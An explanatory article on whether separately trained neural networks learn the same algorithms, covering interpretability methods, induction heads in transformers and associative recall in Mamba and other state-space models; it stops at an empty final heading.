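# Do different neural networks learn the same algorithm for the same task?

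## What would it mean for two networks to run the same algorithm?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction on an example, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Engineers choose this training process but not the algorithm the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover that algorithm by studying the weights and the activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer. Much of this work examines one network at a time. Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

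### What varies from one network to the next

Training starts from random weights and usually takes its data in random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but they gave different answers to some of the questions. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

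Larger models seem to agree more in their outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Since even outputs can agree to different degrees, it is best to compare internal procedures on a narrow task that all the networks get right.

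Networks can also differ in size, in training data and in architecture, the plan that lays down what parts a network has and how they connect. Most of the evidence about algorithms concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for one layer, which comes to this if one leaves out a rescaling step:

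vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" and a "value" at each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the current position. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes the results through a nonlinear layer of neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, so that a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4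 times (e²) as probable.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a particular task. Researchers draw circuits as graphs, though they disagree about what the nodes should be. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to some recognisable property of the input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used whole attention heads, a coarser unit. The choice affects any comparison, since two networks can match at the level of attention heads but still differ in their individual neurons.

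### Four levels of agreement

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the algorithm a system follows from the physical parts that carry it out, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the distinction with programs that sort. One program might use bubble sort, which goes through a list of numbers, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing needs swapping. Another might use merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, both return 1, 2, 4, 5, and since their outputs match for every other list too, comparing outputs can't tell the programs apart.

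Bubble sort and merge sort produce different intermediate results. After one pass, bubble sort has 2, 4, 1, 5, while merge sort has 2, 5 and 1, 4 after sorting each half. Merge sort code looks quite different in Python and C++, but both programs pass through 2, 5 and 1, 4.

Networks can agree in the same ways, with one more level, because a network's implementation includes both its architecture and its weights.

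| Level | Two networks agree if | Sorting programs that agree at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | they give the same answer to every input | bubble sort and merge sort |
| Algorithm | they go through the same sequence of steps | merge sort in Python and in C++ |
| Circuit | the same kinds of components, connected in the same way, carry out those steps | two Python versions with the same functions calling one another |
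| Weights | the numbers themselves match | two copies of one file |

Two networks that agree on one row also agree on the rows above it, but they may differ on the rows below. For example, a transformer and a state-space model could share an algorithm without sharing a circuit, because a state-space model has no attention heads and instead carries a fixed-size memory forward.

The bottom row is too strict to be very useful, because reordering the neurons inside an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the matrices but leaves every output the same. The top row is too loose, and nobody can check it in practice, because researchers test a sample of inputs and two networks that match on the sample may differ on other inputs. Most of the debate is therefore about the two middle rows.

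*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that an algorithm is harder to separate from its implementation in a network than in a program. A programmer can write down merge sort before coding it, but a researcher describes a network's algorithm afterwards and can choose how much detail to include. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours. It is the same algorithm whether the code uses a linked list or a queue. They argue that, in the same way, networks that earlier researchers had credited with different algorithms for modular addition share one. This reasoning is sound but needs a limit, because any two correct procedures for a task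 fit a common description if it is vague enough ("put the list in order somehow"). A claim that two networks share an algorithm is informative only when the shared description is specific enough to predict what a researcher will find inside the next network.

Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from differing standards of equivalence. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) notes that findings for and against convergence seem to contradict each other but use very different standards. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that process computer code, and whether they count as running the same algorithm depends on the standard. Both models devoted circuitry to the same concepts, but they processed them at different depths and built up the circuits differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to say whether data, architecture or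 chance produced the difference.

### Ablation and interchange intervention

To study more than a network's outputs, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component to see what the network can no longer do. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the usual output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues replaced the output with an average instead.

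Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On average, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. Three heads in the late layers normally do most of the copying of "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name belongs there but not which name. The preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name did so instead.

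If the same ablation severely impairs one network and barely affects another, the two may run different algorithms, or they may run the same one with more backup components in the second. Ablation can also give a clearer result. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, greatly reduced the ability of small transformers to use earlier text.

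An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an internal activation with the one the network computes on a different input. It tests what the activation carries, and so bears more directly on the algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits. One hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some internal location, and then adds z. To test it:

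1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at the suspected location, which should encode 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but overwrite that location with the saved activation.
3. Read the output. The hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the location carries nothing the answer depends on, and 15 would suggest that it carries the whole sum. An output of 12 is what we would expect if the location stores x + y, but a network that stores y + z there would also output 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Using the saved activation from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two, because the output would be 12 if the location stores x + y and 15 if it stores y + z. This is why Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs before they accept that the network implements the algorithm. Formal tests of sameness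 build on that requirement.

For language models, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example sentences "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves, for example, the output of one MLP on the first sentence, inserts it during a run on the second, and checks whether the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome". Both sentences are in English and both are about where a landmark is, so a shift points to components that process which landmark it is. This comparison doesn't detect components that do the same thing on both sentences, however important they are.

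The result of a swap also depends on its direction. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one of them in a working run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still works, but copying one good activation into a failing run restores the answer. The first experiment tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient, so the two disagree when components are redundant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that results also depend on the replacement value and on how the output is scored, and that a patch can change behaviour by activating a pathway the network does not ordinarily use.

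Geiger and colleagues also applied their method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, reached 88% accuracy and partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure. An older recurrent design reached 46% and showed no such structure. The mechanisms differ, but because the recurrent network mostly failed at the task, this is not an example of two networks reaching the same answers using different algorithms.

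### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks converge goes back at least to 2015, when researchers looking for "convergent learning" reported that different networks develop highly correlated neurons. But correlation is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector, which would respond to many of the same pictures while doing different jobs.

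Their own essay, from March 2020, framed convergence as a claim about mechanisms. It was the last of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The evidence came from image classifiers. Neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation appeared in four networks with different designs, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. So did neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. The team could also tell from InceptionV1's weights how a curve detector works. Simpler detectors excite it wherever they find a piece of line running along the curve, and inhibit it when they find one in an opposing orientation. The team called their evidence anecdotal and said that establishing universality for circuits would require showing the same weight structure in many networks.

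*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) later quantified this idea in vision, using a method that searches for shared features across the layers of two models at once. A few hundred shared features per pair typically recovered 89 to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both models. This is strong evidence that the shared features are largely enough to reproduce the classifications, but weaker evidence that the two models combine them in the same order.

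Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles govern the solutions, but each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The networks' solutions then belong to one family, and which solution a network learns depends partly on chance. The weak form is easier to satisfy but also easier to misuse, because unless the family is clearly defined, any new circuit can count as a member.

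Barez and colleagues later used the terms differently, with "weak" meaning convergence on algorithms and "strong" meaning convergence on the internal representations themselves. They judge the strong version less well supported. Their distinction concerns what converges, while Chughtai and colleagues ask how much individual networks can still differ. The second question is more useful when the evidence consists of circuits from many training runs.

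The answer determines whether explaining one model helps explain others. If strong universality held, Olah and colleagues suggested, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up what they find in each new network. If even the weak form failed, they would have to start again with every model that matters, and Chughtai and colleagues conclude that effort should then move from small, tractable networks to automated tools for large ones. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) points out that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one task, a single large language model may contain many of them at once. Partial transfer is also possible. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, which studies how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion weights compare numbers, reports a highly consistent circuit across the Qwen family, with a few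 attention heads writing the relevant signal. In other families the same information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components, so an account of one Qwen model would have fit other Qwen models well but not the other families.

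## Do all transformer language models develop induction heads?

If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" comes up again, induction heads raise the logit of "Potter". Researchers have found these heads in nearly every transformer they have checked that has two or more layers, which makes them the best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models. Models differ considerably more in how much they depend on induction heads than in whether they have them.

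### The two-head algorithm

An attention head has two parts with separate weights. The query-key part determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value part determines what it copies from them and how this changes the vector at the current position.

Take the text "Harry Potter waved. Harry" and treat each word as one token. Induction needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "Potter", it copies the identity of "Harry" into a part of the vector that is separate from the part encoding "Potter". The vector now carries both the token and its predecessor.
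2. In a later layer, at the second "Harry", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the part of each vector that holds the preceding token. The key at "Potter" matches "Harry", so the head attends to "Potter".
3. The head's output-value part copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "Potter".

A single ordinary head can't do this, because it computes its attention from the contents of two positions, and the vector at "Potter" contains nothing about the word before it until another head has acted. Olsson and colleagues call this use of two heads K-composition, because the later head builds its keys from the earlier head's output.

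The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It also produces predictable mistakes. On the first page of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" there when their induction heads formed, because they gave "Dursley" too much probability.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which prevents the head from relying on memorised phrases. At each token in the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed it in the first copy (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The usual induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures only the attention. Researchers typically repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and average the share of attention that the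 head gives to the correct token across the second copy.

### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLPs. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion weights. Induction heads formed abruptly in the models with more than one layer, after about 1 to 3 billion tokens of training in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the larger ones.

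In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The team measured this by comparing the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the correct token typically got about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models.

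Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. The researchers suggested that this might be when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They therefore tried two interventions.

The first changed the architecture so that a single head could do induction. Each head's key at a position became a blend of that position's key and the previous one's:

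new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head has its own value of s, between 0 and 1, which is learned during training. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models never show, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. In the second intervention, ablation, the team removed induction heads from small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the improvement from earlier text disappeared. Results were similar in small models with MLPs, but the team considered them only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement, because a head can also contribute through an MLP.

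The large models had no ablations and only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, so the case for them was mostly correlational, supported by some striking examples. In the 13-billion-weight model, one head that passed the random-token test also helped to translate, attending to the English word whose translation should come next in the French or German. Another handled a made-up classification task, in which "June grape" belongs to category 1 and "blue pear" to category 3, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These heads can evidently do more than literal copying, but the examples don't show how much of a large model's use of context depends on them.

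In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described an outside replication that tested the two-head account more directly, by replacing attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches added another 10%. The two-head account is therefore a good approximation, but it leaves out some of what real induction heads do.

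### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, so two models can both have them even if the mechanism differs. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call "pointer arithmetic". GPT-2 adds a position code to each token's vector, so heads can copy positions as well as words. In "Harry Potter waved. Harry", an earlier head attends from the second "Harry" back to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one when it forms its query, so it attends to "Potter" at position 2.

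| | Matching the preceding token | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the earlier head copies | "Harry", to the position of "Potter" | position 1, to the second "Harry" |
| How the induction head finds "Potter" | its key there matches "Harry" | its query points to position 1 + 1 |
| What the induction head copies | "Potter" | "Potter" |

The models that Olsson and colleagues trained could not use pointer arithmetic, because these models do not add position codes to the vectors. The researchers describe GPT-2's induction in a short paragraph without measurements, so it's unclear how much of it uses pointer arithmetic.

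The two mechanisms run the same algorithm if the algorithm is "find the earlier occurrence of the current token, go one place forward, and copy what is there". This description is specific enough to predict where the head will attend on any repeated sequence, and by this standard the networks implement the same algorithm differently. If the description also includes what the network stores and where, the algorithms differ. An interchange intervention should be able to distinguish the mechanisms, because overwriting the information about the preceding token at "Potter" ought to disrupt the first mechanism and leave pointer arithmetic intact. The induction score can't distinguish them, since both produce the same attention pattern.

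### When induction heads fail to form

To develop induction heads, a transformer needs two layers and training text in which copying helps predict the next token, which is normally the case. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that a model could predict 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion tokens in a training set, nearly a third, by finding an earlier matching pair and copying its continuation.

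In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), two-layer models developed no induction heads when trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer, or on longer passages when only 30% of them contained a repeated pair of tokens. Short passages seem to prevent induction heads mainly because natural text rarely repeats itself within so few tokens. Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with the 2022 study, reported that models easily learn induction from passages of four tokens if the data is synthetic.

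Where the heads do form, a simple formula predicts when:

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages the model processes between weight updates, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed times, for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Adding model size didn't significantly improve the prediction, and runs from three seeds closely agreed. This regularity supports a strong form of universality for the existence of induction heads, at least in transformers that train on ordinary text.

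### Removing the heads from billion-weight models

The ablations missing from the 2022 study have since appeared for larger models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested three openly released ones: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each of 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair A B somewhere in 256 tokens and ended with A again. Xu removed the heads that attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers were:

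| Model | Induction heads removed | Correct before | Correct without induction heads | Correct without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

In all three models, removing a few heads nearly eliminated induction. But the models answered only 1 to 5% of the sequences correctly to begin with, and the controls are noisy. In OLMo 1B, removing random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers. In OLMoE, it reduced that number by almost three quarters, so the OLMoE result is weaker evidence about induction heads in particular.

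The control for Pythia 1B was unstable when Xu repeated it with a larger set of 11 heads. Removing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Across eight more random draws, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. One draw lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the induction heads did, while others raised it greatly, and Xu could not find out why. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, which seems like a minimum.

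Two other results make it more likely that the effect is real. Removing six heads, three of them induction heads, from a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights reduced its accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for the control. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads also hurt the prediction of repeated words in ordinary web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

Xu also removed the previous-token heads, eight or nine per model. Induction fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE. We'd expect this if all three models match on the preceding token, whereas pointer arithmetic has no obvious need for previous-token heads. The evidence would be stronger with a separate control, because Xu gives the same control figures as for the removal of induction heads, which involved only three or four heads per model.

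The size of the circuit varies by model. Two heads account for nearly all of the effect in OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE, while in Pythia 1B the effect is spread over six to eleven heads.

Even the random seed can change which heads a network uses. Xu trained a model with 51 million weights six times on simple stories, some of which included a secret code that the model later had to recall. All six networks learned to do this, each with a different set of heads. In one, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Another also relied on heads in its last two layers, but removing the heads in the same positions from the first network had no effect. The first-layer heads cannot be running the two-head algorithm, because there is no earlier layer to supply information about preceding tokens. The codes came from a fixed list of 512 words, so these heads may simply attend to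 any word on the list. If so, the two networks differ in more than the location of their heads.

### Do induction heads carry in-context learning?

Much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from confusing two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that models predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Most other researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, in which a model applies the pattern from worked examples in its prompt to a new case.

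Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. In a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", their outputs would encode something like "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measure how far this restores the right answer.

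Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated, so removing the heads with high induction scores also removes some that contribute to function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt protected the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced it, even when the top induction heads were protected.

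The pattern was reversed on the 2022 measure. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced the advantage in predicting later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed with size. So the 2022 finding holds on its own measure but doesn't extend to few-shot learning in larger models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seemingly contrary results. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on a synthetic prediction task, and severely impaired a 3-billion-weight model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But the task was to predict tokens from patterns earlier in the same sequence, which suits induction heads far better than finding antonyms does. The experiment also set the heads' outputs to zero, which is a harsher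 ablation than replacing them with averages, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

The two kinds of head may also be related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia had high induction scores earlier in training, and they conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which work on abstract patterns and produce outputs that can be understood as function vectors.

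Yin and Steinhardt take their results as evidence against strong universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with model size. The results are evidence against the claim that in-context learning has the same mechanism in every transformer, but not against the narrower claim that transformers of all these sizes contain heads that perform induction.

### What a high induction score shows

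A high score shows that a head attends to the right place on repeated random tokens, but not that it copies the token it finds there. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. These are not induction heads by the full definition, but anyone who measured only attention would count them.

A head can also pass both tests without the model depending on it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by adding snippets to the training text in which 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion weights, induction heads then appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores from the smallest of these models cut its few-shot score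 by only 4.9%, compared with 22.6% for a model trained on natural text alone. The natural-text models had the largest drop at all three sizes tested. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced redundant heads that could stand in for one another. The exact figures call for some caution, because removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model *raised* its score by 17%. At 1 billion weights, higher induction scores did go with greater dependence, since the natural-text model had both.

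Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary transformer with about 3 billion weights. The second was "grown", meaning they started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training. The third was "looped", meaning it ran the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

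In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers. The grown model ended with a higher average induction score than the ordinary model and depended more on its induction heads. The looped model had the same training data as the ordinary one, and its strongest heads had about the same induction scores. But removing a large enough share of the induction heads hurt the looped model more, both in few-shot learning and in predicting later tokens, a difference that only ablation revealed. These results come from one model of each kind.

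## How do state-space models recall what attention looks up?

A state-space model (SSM) has no attention heads, so it can't have induction heads, but it can still learn to continue "Harry" with "Potter". *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best-known SSM and reported training a two-layer version on this kind of task, with sequences of 256 tokens. The model then answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. Some researchers say Mamba uses the transformer's algorithm here, and others say it uses a different mechanism.

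### A memory of fixed size

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. An SSM keeps only a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes. At each token it updates the state and computes an output from it:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

A sets how much of the old state survives, B how the input enters, and C what the layer reads out. In earlier SSMs these were the same at every token. Gu and Dao made B, C and the size of the update depend on the current token, which lets the model store some tokens and ignore others. In the simplest case the update becomes:

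new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × input

The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If g is near 0, the token leaves the state almost unchanged, and if g is near 1, the token overwrites it. This is how Mamba could handle a million tokens when it had to keep the one relevant token in its state and skip the rest.

Each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which acts before the state update. It replaces the input at each position with a weighted mix of that input and the three before it. The weights are learned, but they don't depend on which tokens are present. The state carries information over longer distances.

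Most research on how SSMs retrieve information uses associative recall. The model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give its value:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe how a single simplified Mamba layer can do this:

1. At "3", the convolution combines "3" with the token before it, "C".
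2. The layer adds "3" to the state at an address that it computes from "C".
3. At the final "C", the layer computes the same address and reads out "3".

In mathematical terms, the layer multiplies each value vector by its key vector to get a small matrix, and the state is the sum of these matrices. Multiplying the state by the query gives:

output = sum over all pairs of value × (key · query)

If every key has its own dimension, key · query is 1 for "C" and 0 for "A", "F" and "D", so only "3" is left. The layer also stores useless pairs, such as "C" under "2", but these don't affect the result because "2" is never a query.

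This circuit needs step 1 because, without the convolution, the layer would have to store "3" without any information about the token before it. A transformer solves the same problem with a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### Where seven architectures store the pair

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used interchange interventions to find out how different architectures solve associative recall. They trained small two-layer models from scratch on sequences with 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Besides ordinary attention and Mamba, they tested five other designs:

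- Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention
- DeltaNet, whose update replaces whatever the state already holds under a key
- H3, an older SSM
- Hyena and BaseConv, which rely on convolutions

Each architecture came in five widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per token, and the team tried a range of learning rates for each.

The test starts by corrupting the key. In the example above, this means replacing the first "C" with another letter, after which the model has no way to know that the answer is "3". The researchers then restored the original activation at a single position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the right answer came back. There are three informative positions:

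- If restoring the value position ("3") works, the first layer has attached the key to the value, and the second layer uses this to find the answer. Arora and colleagues call this induction.
- If restoring the query position (the final "C") works, the first layer has already found the answer. They call this direct retrieval.
- If restoring the key position works, the first layer has done nothing important, and the second layer does the whole job.

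The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
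| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In every architecture that learned the task to some degree, one position restores nearly everything and the other two almost nothing. Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena use direct retrieval. H3 and BaseConv barely learned the task, so we can learn little about mechanisms from their rows.

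Width affected accuracy but rarely the mechanism. Attention was essentially perfect from width 32 up, while Mamba improved gradually from 74% at width 32 to 90% at width 256. The only exception among the successful models was the width-32 Mamba, where restoring the key position worked. That model retrieved the answer directly too, but in its second layer.

Direct retrieval needs only one layer, so an architecture that uses it should still work with one. Arora and colleagues confirmed this with a one-layer Mamba of width 256, which answered 96% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for the two-layer version. Attention and Based failed with a single layer.

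### What Mamba's convolution does

"Direct retrieval" describes where the answer appears, but not how the layer finds it. Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's convolution from its usual four tokens. Mamba still learned the task with a convolution of three or two tokens, but failed with one token, which mixes in no neighbours, or with no convolution. The Based model also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

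Arora and colleagues then repeated the corruption test inside Mamba's layers, restoring the output of the convolution. Ten of their trained Mambas performed well enough to test. In nine, restoring the convolution's output in the first layer at the token *after* the value recovered the answer. In the example this token is "F", the next key, where a four-token convolution can still reach both "C" and "3". In the tenth, the information about the key was at the value, as in a transformer, but in the second layer. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, but that it associates the key with the value and then retrieves the value within a single layer.

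Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, a different team from the one that studied GPT-2 small, had already found the same odd position in a pretrained language model. They studied Mamba-130M, which has 130 million weights and 24 layers, using random sequences of the form A B ... A. Their method, path patching, is an interchange intervention that lets the replaced activation affect the output only along chosen paths. They worked backwards from the answer in three steps:

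1. They replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a run that contained a different token in place of B. In layer 17 (counting from 0), this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. The next most consistent effect was in layer 20, with a drop of 0.7 to 2.0.
2. They replaced the input to layer 17's state at one position at a time. Only the token after B mattered much, and replacing it lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8.
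3. They replaced the inputs to layer 17's convolution. Changing either A or B at its own position lowered the logit by at least 8, so the convolution must bring the two together at the following token.

If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 in B's logit makes B about 8,000 times less likely relative to any other token. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "off-by-one" and report an early sign of it in indirect-object identification. They don't know why it arises. The off-by-one position can't be essential to the algorithm, because the circuit that Koren and colleagues describe has to join the key and value at the value itself. Its convolution covers only two tokens, so from the token after the value it would no longer reach the key.

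### The same algorithm or a different one?

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, while Arora and colleagues emphasise that architectures with similar accuracy can have substantially different mechanisms. But the two studies largely agree about what happens inside Mamba. In both, a convolution joins the key and the value one token late, and that layer's state stores the pair until the query arrives. The pretrained model did this mostly in just one of its 24 layers.

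The disagreement is about the level of description. Both architectures attach each token to the one before it, store the result, match the current token against the stored predecessors, and output the token that followed. This description predicts that any SSM that solves the task must combine key and value before it can retrieve the value, and that breaking this step will destroy recall. At the level of circuits, though, the models differ in which components perform these steps, in the number of layers, and in the position where key and value are combined.

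The description leaves out how the pairs are stored. A transformer keeps each pair at its own position, while an SSM adds them all into one state, where they can interfere. McCracken and colleagues treated the data structure as part of the implementation in their example of breadth-first search, and by that standard Mamba and the transformer share an algorithm. For predicting when recall will fail, it is more useful to count the storage as part of the algorithm.

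### Mamba without its convolution

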